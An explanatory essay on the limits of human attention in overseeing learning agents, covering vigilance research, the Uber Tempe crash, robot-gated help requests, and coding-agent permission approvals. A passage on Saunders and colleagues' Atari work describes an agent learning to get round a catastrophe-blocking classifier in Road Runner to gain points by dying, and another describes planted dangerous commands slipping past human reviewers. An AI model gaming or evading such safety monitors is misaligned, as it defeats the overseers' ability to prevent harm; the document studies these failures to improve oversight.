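Suppose a person watching an agent at first catches 84 per cent of errors and steps in at 2.3 per cent of harmless moments, which gives her a sensitivity of 3 and a criterion of 0.5. Later she catches only 69 per cent of errors. If her false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.6 per cent, her sensitivity is still 3 but her criterion has risen to 1. She can tell errors from harmless moments as well as before, but waits for stronger evidence before stepping in. If her false-alarm rate is still 2.3 per cent, her sensitivity has fallen to 2.5.

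Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71, measured against the random variation within each study. The average fall ranged from 0.38 to 0.91 across the types of task with at least five conditions. They concluded that people lose some ability to tell signals from non-signals in a wide range of tasks.

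Thomson and colleagues later objected that many such tasks produce almost no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer hits, which lowers the sensitivity the formula gives. They tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added a few words for other animals to the easy non-targets, to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and these decoys, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but they think dismissing them all goes too far.

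People may also stop looking for a while. McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted curves to people's responses to weak and strong signals, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses late in the task. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of data and also found more lapses, but no evidence of lower sensitivity. A clearer camera view would help an operator whose sensitivity has fallen, but not one whose attention has lapsed.

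Researchers also disagree about whether exhaustion or boredom causes the decline in performance. Resource-depletion theories hold that sustained watching is demanding and stressful and uses up a limited mental resource (*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, 2025). Other theories hold that attention drifts because the task is dull and something else seems more worthwhile. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline in performance and the growth of mind wandering or media multitasking. They take these results as evidence that motivation plays a role, but conclude that no single theory explains the decline.

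Mackworth's own results fit boredom somewhat better than exhaustion. In one version of the test, a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder, and their performance rose sharply without any rest. But warning other participants to be especially alert at certain times made no difference. The recovery after a half-hour break fits both explanations, because a break should refresh a bored person as well as a tired one.

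An exhausted operator needs an easier job, while a bored one may need more to do. The evidence on giving people more to do is mixed. In experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once missed signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. In another experiment, the performance of people who monitored three displays began to decline from the first signal. A second robot might therefore keep an operator alert or overload her.

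### The rarer the error, the easier it is to miss

Rare events are hard to catch even in a short session. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security screeners.

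If the operator misses errors at these rates during her hour beside the robot, she at first misses about 13 of the 180 errors that call for a takeover. After the robot has improved, it makes six such errors and she misses about two. The improvement is worth having because she misses fewer errors in total, but the number she misses falls only to about a seventh, while the number the robot makes falls to a thirtieth. The rates come from still images, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a moving robot.

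*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger when the difference in how often targets appeared was larger. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

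The true average is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those lacked the necessary data. Most of the experiments had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, and very few went below 1 per cent, where a nearly finished robot policy should be.

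The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. If targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A robot operator gets similar feedback each time she doesn't intervene and the robot inserts the plug. But Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced or removed the decline over time. Both findings could hold for the same operator if feedback keeps her interested and also teaches her that errors are rare.

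Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with frequent targets and feedback into long sessions with rare targets and no feedback. This loosened people's criterion, and they remained readier to report a target after the short blocks ended. A robot operator might benefit similarly from occasionally reviewing a few minutes of recordings full of mistakes.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict Caruso and colleagues. Someone who has stopped looking makes few hits and few false alarms, which, as Klein and Feltmate point out, is hard to distinguish from a change of criterion.

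### Trusting a system that usually works

Some people watch a machine less closely because they trust it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), describes *automation complacency* as insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in 1993 in people monitoring a simulated industrial system, and later researchers found it in air traffic control. According to the NTSB, complacency is weaker in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

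*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) describes the best-documented case in a vehicle still under development. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

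The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to leave such situations to the operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

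Investigators ruled out fatigue as the explanation. By the time of the crash, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and the operator had been at the wheel for about 45. Uber recommended a break after two and a half hours of driving and required one after four and a half. A limit based on Mackworth's half-hour at the wheel would have given her a break before the crash, but she had been streaming the show for the whole trip, so she was distracted before the half-hour was up. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. On this trip she spent nearly a third of the time looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

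The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't establish that, because a person may watch television during a dull job whether or not she trusts the machine. But she was not the only operator to use a phone. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, although it seldom checked the recordings from its in-car cameras.

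Uber had removed other protections against an inattentive operator. Each test car used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. It had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, to avoid interference between the two systems. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

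When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber left the factory braking on and put a second operator back in each car. It also installed cameras that alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

### Fatigue among people who train agents

Unlike the operator in Tempe, GUIDE's trainers gave scores throughout their ten minutes, so they were more likely to tire of judging than to lose focus while waiting for an error.

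Trainers who are free to stop give less feedback as a session goes on, as they did when training Knox and Stone's Tetris agents and Arumugam and colleagues' Minecraft agents. Neither case is good evidence of fatigue, because trainers have less reason to respond once the agent does what they want or stops improving.

GUIDE trainers had to keep scoring, so tiredness would reduce the quality of their scores rather than the number. The inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen found could reflect either tiredness or rising standards. To tell which, researchers could have trainers score the same clips early in a session, late in the session and after a break. After the break, trainers' scores should return to their earlier levels if they had been tired, but not if they had raised their standards.

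Jittery movement can also tire people, as Peng and colleagues' participants found. Over a longer session, though, practice can outweigh fatigue. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) had 20 people guide a simulated rescue robot through the same course five times in about 75 minutes. They could steer with a joystick or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. In each run, they also spent 30 seconds judging whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical. All had trained for 20 to 25 minutes and passed a test beforehand, yet they were still improving at both tasks at the end.

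The participants had a three-minute break after the third run to prevent fatigue, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire only after the last run. The study therefore can't show how their workload changed during the session or how much the break helped. They were also busy most of the time, unlike an operator who rarely has to help her robot. But the study suggests that a newcomer's corrections may get better during the first hour.

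The evidence for short breaks comes mainly from vigilance research. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like dial for double steps and also pressed buttons in response to flashes of light. As the session went on, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. Both effects were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second break every five minutes. For a robot operator, such breaks would lengthen an hour's training by about 10 per cent, whereas resting for half an hour after every half-hour would nearly double it.

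Some robot tasks already include breaks from watching. In HIL-SERL's timing belt task, for example, a person had to set up a new attempt at least every 40 seconds on average. These breaks probably make watching less monotonous, although handling the parts is also work.

### What an intervention rate leaves out

Many robot-learning papers use the intervention rate to show that their method saves human effort. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) does so for Sirius, a system designed to keep learning while the robot works. An operator watches and takes over when necessary, and the policy learns from the recorded steps by weighted behaviour cloning.

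Sirius sorts the steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's ordinary steps, and its last 15 steps before each intervention. If P(c) is a class's share of the data and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training, each step in the class gets the weight

w = P\*(c) / P(c)

Sirius reweights the training data so that interventions make up half of the total, demonstrations keep their original share and ordinary robot steps make up the rest. It gives no weight to the steps just before interventions. If the data consist of 60 per cent ordinary steps, 25 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent interventions and 5 per cent steps just before interventions, each intervention step has a weight of 5, each demonstration step 1 and each ordinary step about 0.42.

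Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including fitting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds of work and training, its policies had the highest success rates on all four. Human workload, measured as the percentage of steps in which the operator was in control, fell over the rounds.

The researchers did not measure fatigue, attention or mental workload. They call their measure "simplistic" and acknowledge that the operator still had to monitor the robot constantly. Each task had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

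An intervention rate can also fall, even to zero, because the operator has stopped paying attention. In Sirius, the robot and operator together completed every task, so the operator can't have missed an error that ruined an attempt, but she may have let clumsy movements go uncorrected.

Slow reactions would also affect what the robot learns. Sirius ignores the 15 steps before each intervention because its operator took about two seconds, on average, to react to a mistake. If, late in a session, she took four seconds to react, the first two seconds of the mistake would count as ordinary robot behaviour, and the policy would learn to copy them.

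As the robot improves, each round also takes longer to watch. A round of Sirius ends when the operator's interventions total a third as many steps as the original demonstrations. If that amounts to 18 minutes of steering, she has to watch for one hour when she intervenes 30 per cent of the time, and for 30 hours when she intervenes 1 per cent of the time.

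## Can the agent decide when it needs a person?

An operator who watches for 30 hours to give 18 minutes of help could spend most of that time on something else if the robot called her when it needed help. Researchers call methods that work this way *robot-gated*, as opposed to *human-gated* methods such as HG-DAgger.

The difficulty is that the robot now has to detect its own mistakes. An operator in another room won't see a jam unless the robot calls her, whereas an operator at the bench might notice it herself.

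### Disagreement, novelty and risk

One common trigger for requesting human help is disagreement among several policies. Suppose engineers train five policies on different random samples of the same demonstrations, and each outputs a distance to move the plug sideways. If the outputs are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 millimetres, their variance is 0.004. If they are −3, 2, 4, −1 and 3, it is 6.8. Policies tend to agree where demonstrations were plentiful, so a high variance suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

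Policies trained on the same data can also share a mistake. If every demonstration used a black socket, all five may steer towards a black screw hole with hardly any variance between them. They may also disagree where it doesn't matter, such as when the arm could pass an obstacle on either side. In a cup-moving task in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot that called for help whenever disagreement was high had an intervention rate of 16 per cent. The rate was 10 per cent when a person watched and decided for herself when to intervene. It was 6 per cent with the paper's own method, which requests corrections only when the policy cannot produce a movement that suits the task.

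Another way to detect unfamiliar states is to train a network to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The trained network makes small errors on states it has often seen and larger ones on new states. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) used this error to let agents in a grid world decide when to ask one another for advice. But the error reflects how new a state is, not how difficult, so an agent may ask for help in a harmless new state and fail to ask in a familiar one it still handles badly. For example, a robot may still jam the plug at the rim of the socket after reaching that position a thousand times.

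Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore added a second trigger based on the risk of failure. A critic learns Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task by itself, and

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

The robot asks for help if either the variance or the risk exceeds its threshold. It takes back control only when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past values. This condition is stricter than the one for asking for help, so that control doesn't keep passing back and forth.

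Discounting can distort the risk estimate. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps gets an estimated risk of about 0.4, while one that is five steps from the goal with a 70 per cent chance of success gets 0.33. The start of a long task can therefore look riskier than a point near its end where failure is more likely.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. With either trigger removed, it succeeded in 49. The triggers may not account for all of the improvement, because the person was in control for 42 per cent of the steps in successful training attempts, compared with 17 per cent with HG-DAgger. The robot asked for help less often than the person would have stepped in, but the person stayed in control for longer.

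### Fitting the calls to a budget

Someone has to set these thresholds, and a small change can lead to many more calls. Hoque and colleagues let the operator specify α, the share of steps at which she is willing to receive a call. Their method then sets the threshold so that a share α of past scores exceed it.

Suppose the plug robot estimates its risk once a second and its operator can take about four calls an hour. An hour has 3,600 checks, so calling the operator on a fraction α = 0.001 of them gives 3.6 calls. The engineers sort the last 10,000 risk scores and set the threshold just below the ten highest, at 0.6.

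Adding a second trigger with the same α can double the number of calls. In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues set α to 1 per cent, and the robot called for help because of novelty at 1.15 per cent of steps and because of risk at 0.79 per cent. They describe each rate as approximately within the budget, but the total was nearly twice α.

Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 checks came just before a jam. In ten of them the risk score was above 0.6, so the robot called. In the other ten the robot was steering towards a screw hole that looked like the socket, and the score was 0.05. All ten calls are justified, but the operator gets no call before the other ten jams. Doubling the budget may not help, because the ten next-highest scores could all come from harmless moments. If 3,000 scores were 0.05 or higher, the robot would have to call at 30 per cent of its checks, or 1,080 times an hour, to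 catch every jam.

This happens when the critic ranks a dangerous moment below harmless ones, and no choice of α can correct that ranking. Overconfidence alone does not cause it. If the critic halved every risk score, the same ten would still be the highest, and a recalculated threshold of 0.3 would produce the same calls.

The budget also sets how often the robot calls, regardless of how many errors it makes. When engineers recalculate the threshold, a robot that has nearly mastered its task will still call at its worst 0.1 per cent of moments, and a poor one will call no more often. α is not a firm limit either. If the lighting changes, most camera images may look new, and the robot could call far more often than planned until the threshold adjusts. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower α at night, when fewer operators are available, although the robot would not make fewer mistakes then.

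### A fixed amount of advice

A budget can also be a fixed number of pieces of advice. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a beginner by telling it which action to take, at most n times. They measured the importance of a state by how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q holds the teacher's action values. If lining up the plug is worth 0.9 and shoving it 0.81, the importance is 0.09. At the edge of the table, where a wrong movement loses the plug for good, the values might be 0.9 and 0, for an importance of 0.9.

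| Rule | When the teacher gives advice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first n states | May run out before the hard part |
| Importance advising | When I(s) reaches a threshold | The student may already know what to do |
| Mistake correcting | In important states, if the student announces a wrong action | The student must announce every action |
| Predictive advising | In important states, if the teacher predicts a wrong action | Wrong predictions waste or delay advice |

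The effect of a fixed amount of advice depended on when the student received it. In Mountain Car, the teacher predicted the student's action correctly only about half the time at best, compared with a third by guessing. A student that started with optimistic action values, which help an agent explore by itself, benefited much less from advice because it kept trying untested actions before repeating the advised one.

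The teacher still observes every state, so these rules would not reduce the time a human teacher spends watching. Later methods let the student ask for advice. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes students that build a model of the teacher from past advice and reuse it, and proposes using that model's uncertainty to decide when to ask for more. This again depends on the student detecting when it needs advice. An agent that wrongly values a shove at 0.9 and lining up at 0.2 has a wide gap between its action values, just as a competent one would.

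### Asking only when help is useful

Asking for help may not benefit a struggling robot if the person makes matters worse, as novices sometimes did in the tunnel study. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict both how well it would perform alone and how much a person's intervention would achieve. They used records of simulated tunnel exploration and a model of human interventions based on 27 people.

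A simpler robot in the comparison called for help when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had uncovered no new ground in 10 seconds. The learned policy instead earns a reward of 1 for each step that uncovers new ground and −1 for each step that doesn't. A call earns between 6 and 11 if the intervention that follows is useful, and −1 if it is useless. When nobody responds to a call, the robot earns 1 if it stays stuck, because the call was justified, and −1 if it makes progress.

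A slightly useful call thus earns at least six times as much as a step of independent progress. This could encourage a robot to request help it doesn't need, but apparently it did not. In simulation and with a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary calls. It helped novices most, without making experts' results worse.

### Letting a machine do the rescuing

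If a program can detect trouble, it may also be able to deal with it. *UniIntervene*, from June 2026, adds such a program to HIL-SERL. A value network estimates how far the task has progressed, from V = 0 at the start to 1 at success. Over the last eight steps, the program then adds up the shortfall from an expected gain ε of 0.005 per step:

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (ε − ΔV)

where ΔV is the change in V at the step i steps ago. The program takes over when its estimate of R reaches zero. If V has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is 0.02 and the program steps in. If V rose by 0.01 in each of seven steps and then fell by 0.01, R is still negative and the robot carries on. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also tend to step in when progress stalls. (The factor 1 − V is supposed to make a takeover less likely near the goal. Taken literally, it can't, because it changes the size of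 R but not its sign.)

To recover, the program searches 120 to 240 stored examples for the one most like the current situation, and steers towards the better state that followed it. The stored examples may include nothing suitable for a new kind of failure. The program also won't step in if V keeps rising while the arm approaches the wrong hole.

Across five real tasks, the average success rate rose from 81 per cent with plain HIL-SERL to 88, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. The paper reports these as a relative gain of 8.6 per cent and a relative reduction of 57 per cent. The gain amounts to seven more successes in 100 trials, which could be chance. In the same laboratory's next study, with a partly different set of tasks, both methods had a success rate of 83.67 per cent. The human share again fell, from 54 to 19 per cent, so the saving in control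 time is the more reliable result. That saving does not account for any human work in the earlier recordings from which the program learned.

That second study introduced *UniIntervene++* in October 2026. Before training starts, UniIntervene learns when to intervene, and it doesn't change its rule as the robot improves. UniIntervene++ learns during training which of three controllers should act next: the robot's own policy, a program that steers back to a demonstrated path, or a *CodePolicy*. The CodePolicy estimates where the objects are and carries out a plan for the task, such as opening the gripper and grasping again. The scheduler that chooses among them receives the task reward minus a penalty for each use of assistance and another for the time taken.

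UniIntervene++ regularly makes the robot act alone for a while, because a scheduler that relied on a dependable helper would never detect that the robot no longer needed it. If the robot repeatedly keeps pace with the demonstration and stays close to its path, the periods alone get longer. In a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent during training, and its share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

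The average success rate over five tasks was 89.67 per cent, with a person in control for 0.77 per cent of the steps. The robot still relied heavily on help from machines, since its own policy was not in control for 56 per cent of the steps. Most of the benefit came from the CodePolicy. When the researchers removed it in two tasks, the robot never succeeded in either. A scheduler that chose among the three controllers with fixed probabilities reached success rates of 75 and 80 per cent, compared with 88 and 85 for the learned one. Much of the human contribution may therefore have shifted from controlling the robot to designing the task plan.

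A person remained available to take over for safety. The ring task took 131 minutes of training, and the person steered for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. The paper doesn't report how long the person spent watching. But most takeovers came early in training, when the robot entered unsafe states, so someone presumably had to be watching at least then. UniIntervene++ replaces the operator's routine corrections, but it has no trigger to call her back if she leaves the room.

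### Allowing for a tired helper

All these rules treat a call as equally useful whether the person has just arrived or has already answered a hundred. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed FALCON, a system that accounts for how much work the person has already done. It decides whether an AI classifier or a person should label each image, rather than controlling a robot.

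FALCON assumes that a person first warms up and then tires. If ρ is the number of images she has judged so far, her accuracy rises from w₀ to a peak:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / ρ_peak)²

and then falls towards a base level:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k · (ρ − ρ_mid)))

where ρ_mid is the middle of the decline and k its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, she starts at 80 per cent, peaks at 95 after five images, and is still above 94 after 50. She then drops to 72.5 per cent at 100 images and about 50 at 150.

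The system sees each image together with ρ and earns 1 for every correct answer, whether the person or the classifier gives it. During training, one penalty grows for as long as the person's share of the images is above an upper limit, and another grows for as long as it is below a lower limit. FALCON thus learns to save her for the images where she adds most. In an extreme case, she might be 95 per cent accurate on the next image she labels, whichever it is, and 50 per cent accurate on the one after that. Suppose the classifier has a 70 per cent chance of getting the first image right and a 40 per cent chance of getting the second right. Giving her both yields 1.45 correct answers on average, even though she would do better than the classifier on each. Giving her only the second yields 1.65, because it is then the next image she labels and she is 95 per cent accurate on it.

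Averaged over all divisions of the work, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on four image collections. With training for each fatigue pattern, its lead on one collection grew from 0.8 points when people hardly tired to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5 with rapid fatigue.

The researchers simulated all the human answers in these tests, so no tired person took part. They generated the answers from the same kind of curve that FALCON trains on, while the rival methods assume that people never tire. In one check, they based the simulated answers on a decline measured in radiologists, from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 mammogram readings.

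FALCON also assumes that images handled by the classifier don't tire the person, and that she doesn't recover during a session. It would therefore treat an operator who has waited an hour for her first call as if she had just started. That may be reasonable if she spent the hour reading, but research on vigilance suggests it isn't if she had to watch the robot.

### One person and several robots

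An operator who only answers calls can look after more than one robot. Hoque and colleagues express the burden on her as

B = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of calls, I is the number of steps she steers per call, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back. Long interventions are worthwhile if they prevent enough switches. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's figures give a lower burden than HG-DAgger's only if L exceeds about 38 steps. This comparison favours HG-DAgger, though, because B leaves out the time she spends watching.

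Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task for 350 steps. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three and chose when to step in. With the other methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. SafeDAgger signals when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for returning control to the robot.

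| Method | Interventions | Steps steered by the person | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger was worse than having the person watch everything. Participants found it more frustrating than LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to the constant switching. Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants steered for half the session and each of the three robots spent about 7 per cent of its time waiting for them, so helping the robots was close to a full-time job.

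Waiting times grow quickly as more robots share one operator. Suppose each robot runs for ten minutes on average before it calls, and each call takes two minutes, one to understand the situation and one to fix it. In a standard queueing model where these times vary at random, four robots keep the operator busy 60 per cent of the time, and a call waits 1.3 minutes on average. With eight robots, she is busy 93 per cent of the time and the average wait is 5.2 minutes. If she understood each situation immediately, eight robots would keep her busy 66 per cent of the time and the average wait would be only 1.1 minutes. Showing her the last few seconds before each call might therefore help as much as a better trigger.

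Her own state affects how fast she responds. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, combined earlier findings in a model of one operator who judges evidence that a drone collects from several sites. The model tracks u, the share of recent time in which she was busy:

du/dt = (b − u) / τ

where b is 1 while she works and 0 while she rests, and τ determines how quickly the past stops counting. She is slow to start a task when u is very high or very low. If u climbs above a set limit, the system gives her a rest of length

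τ · ln(u / u_best)

which brings u back to its best value. With τ = 10 minutes, u = 0.9 and a best value of 0.6, she rests for four minutes. Her memory of each site also fades between visits, so she starts the next judgement with only part of what she had concluded before.

The model includes rest as a remedy for an overworked operator but has no remedy for one with too little to do, which is the more likely problem once robots seldom request help. Giving her more robots would keep her busier, but she would return to each one less often and remember less about it when it needed help.

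## What do limits on attention mean for overseeing deployed AI?

An operator who teaches a robot can stop once the robot works well. Suppose the plug-inserting arm succeeds in all 100 test trials and she moves on to another job. The arm then runs for eight hours a day, making an attempt every ten seconds. If it fails once in 10,000 attempts, a plug will jam every three or four days on average, but her trials had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

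She could have watched for longer, but ruling out rare failures takes many attempts. If an arm makes n attempts without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 flawless attempts, or 83 hours of watching. The result would apply only to the conditions she saw, so if the supplier changed the shape of the plug, she would have to start counting again.

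Short periods of human guidance can be enough to train an AI, but that isn't evidence that short periods of oversight are enough once it is deployed. A trainer mostly deals with common mistakes, which an untrained agent makes within minutes, while an overseer has to catch rare and new mistakes for as long as the system runs. Good training also makes errors rarer, which makes oversight harder because people miss a larger share of errors when there are few.

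### Handing the watch over to a classifier

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to end human oversight partway through training. They wanted agents to learn Atari games without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. During training, a person checked each action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

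Two of the researchers watched the agent play in a slowed-down game. They chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In both games, the agent learned to play well and never caused a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. It still lost one about every 10,000 frames, compared with every 200 frames without oversight.

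The classifier had to stay on permanently. Other agents, which were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The agents stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when both learning and random action selection were switched off. A deployed system that no longer learns should therefore be less prone to this problem.

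An early classifier for Road Runner failed long after the person had left. Agents can gain points in this game by dying at the right moment, because they then replay part of the easy first level. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote, which the classifier apparently didn't recognise as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. As with a frozen reward model, the agent had found a situation that nobody had labelled. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained classifier cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

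Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time their method needs:

C = t · ρ · N

The human time required is t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

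A competent agent takes more human attention to oversee than a beginner. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with agents that seek out danger early, or calling a human overseer only when the agent nears unfamiliar states. The second approach works only if every new kind of catastrophe triggers a call.

Later researchers automated more of the person's job. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a classifier that detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. *UniIntervene* takes a similar approach with real robots.

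### How people supervise coding agents

Many software developers now do the job of the person in the Atari experiment. They use coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on the developer's computer, and these agents often ask for permission before acting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of such requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer might approve 97 per cent of them, and a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

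Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may also have got through the most requests.

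Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic alternative, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. People are probably more careful with their own files, but two independent surveys suggest that many still aren't very careful.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to check requests less closely and did not compensate with other safeguards.

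For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, nearly half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to ration attention if they do it. Anthropic's testers should also have looked harder at a clearly dangerous command, but most of them approved it.

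People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

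More interruptions don't necessarily mean more safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also comes too late if a command deletes files in a fraction of a second.

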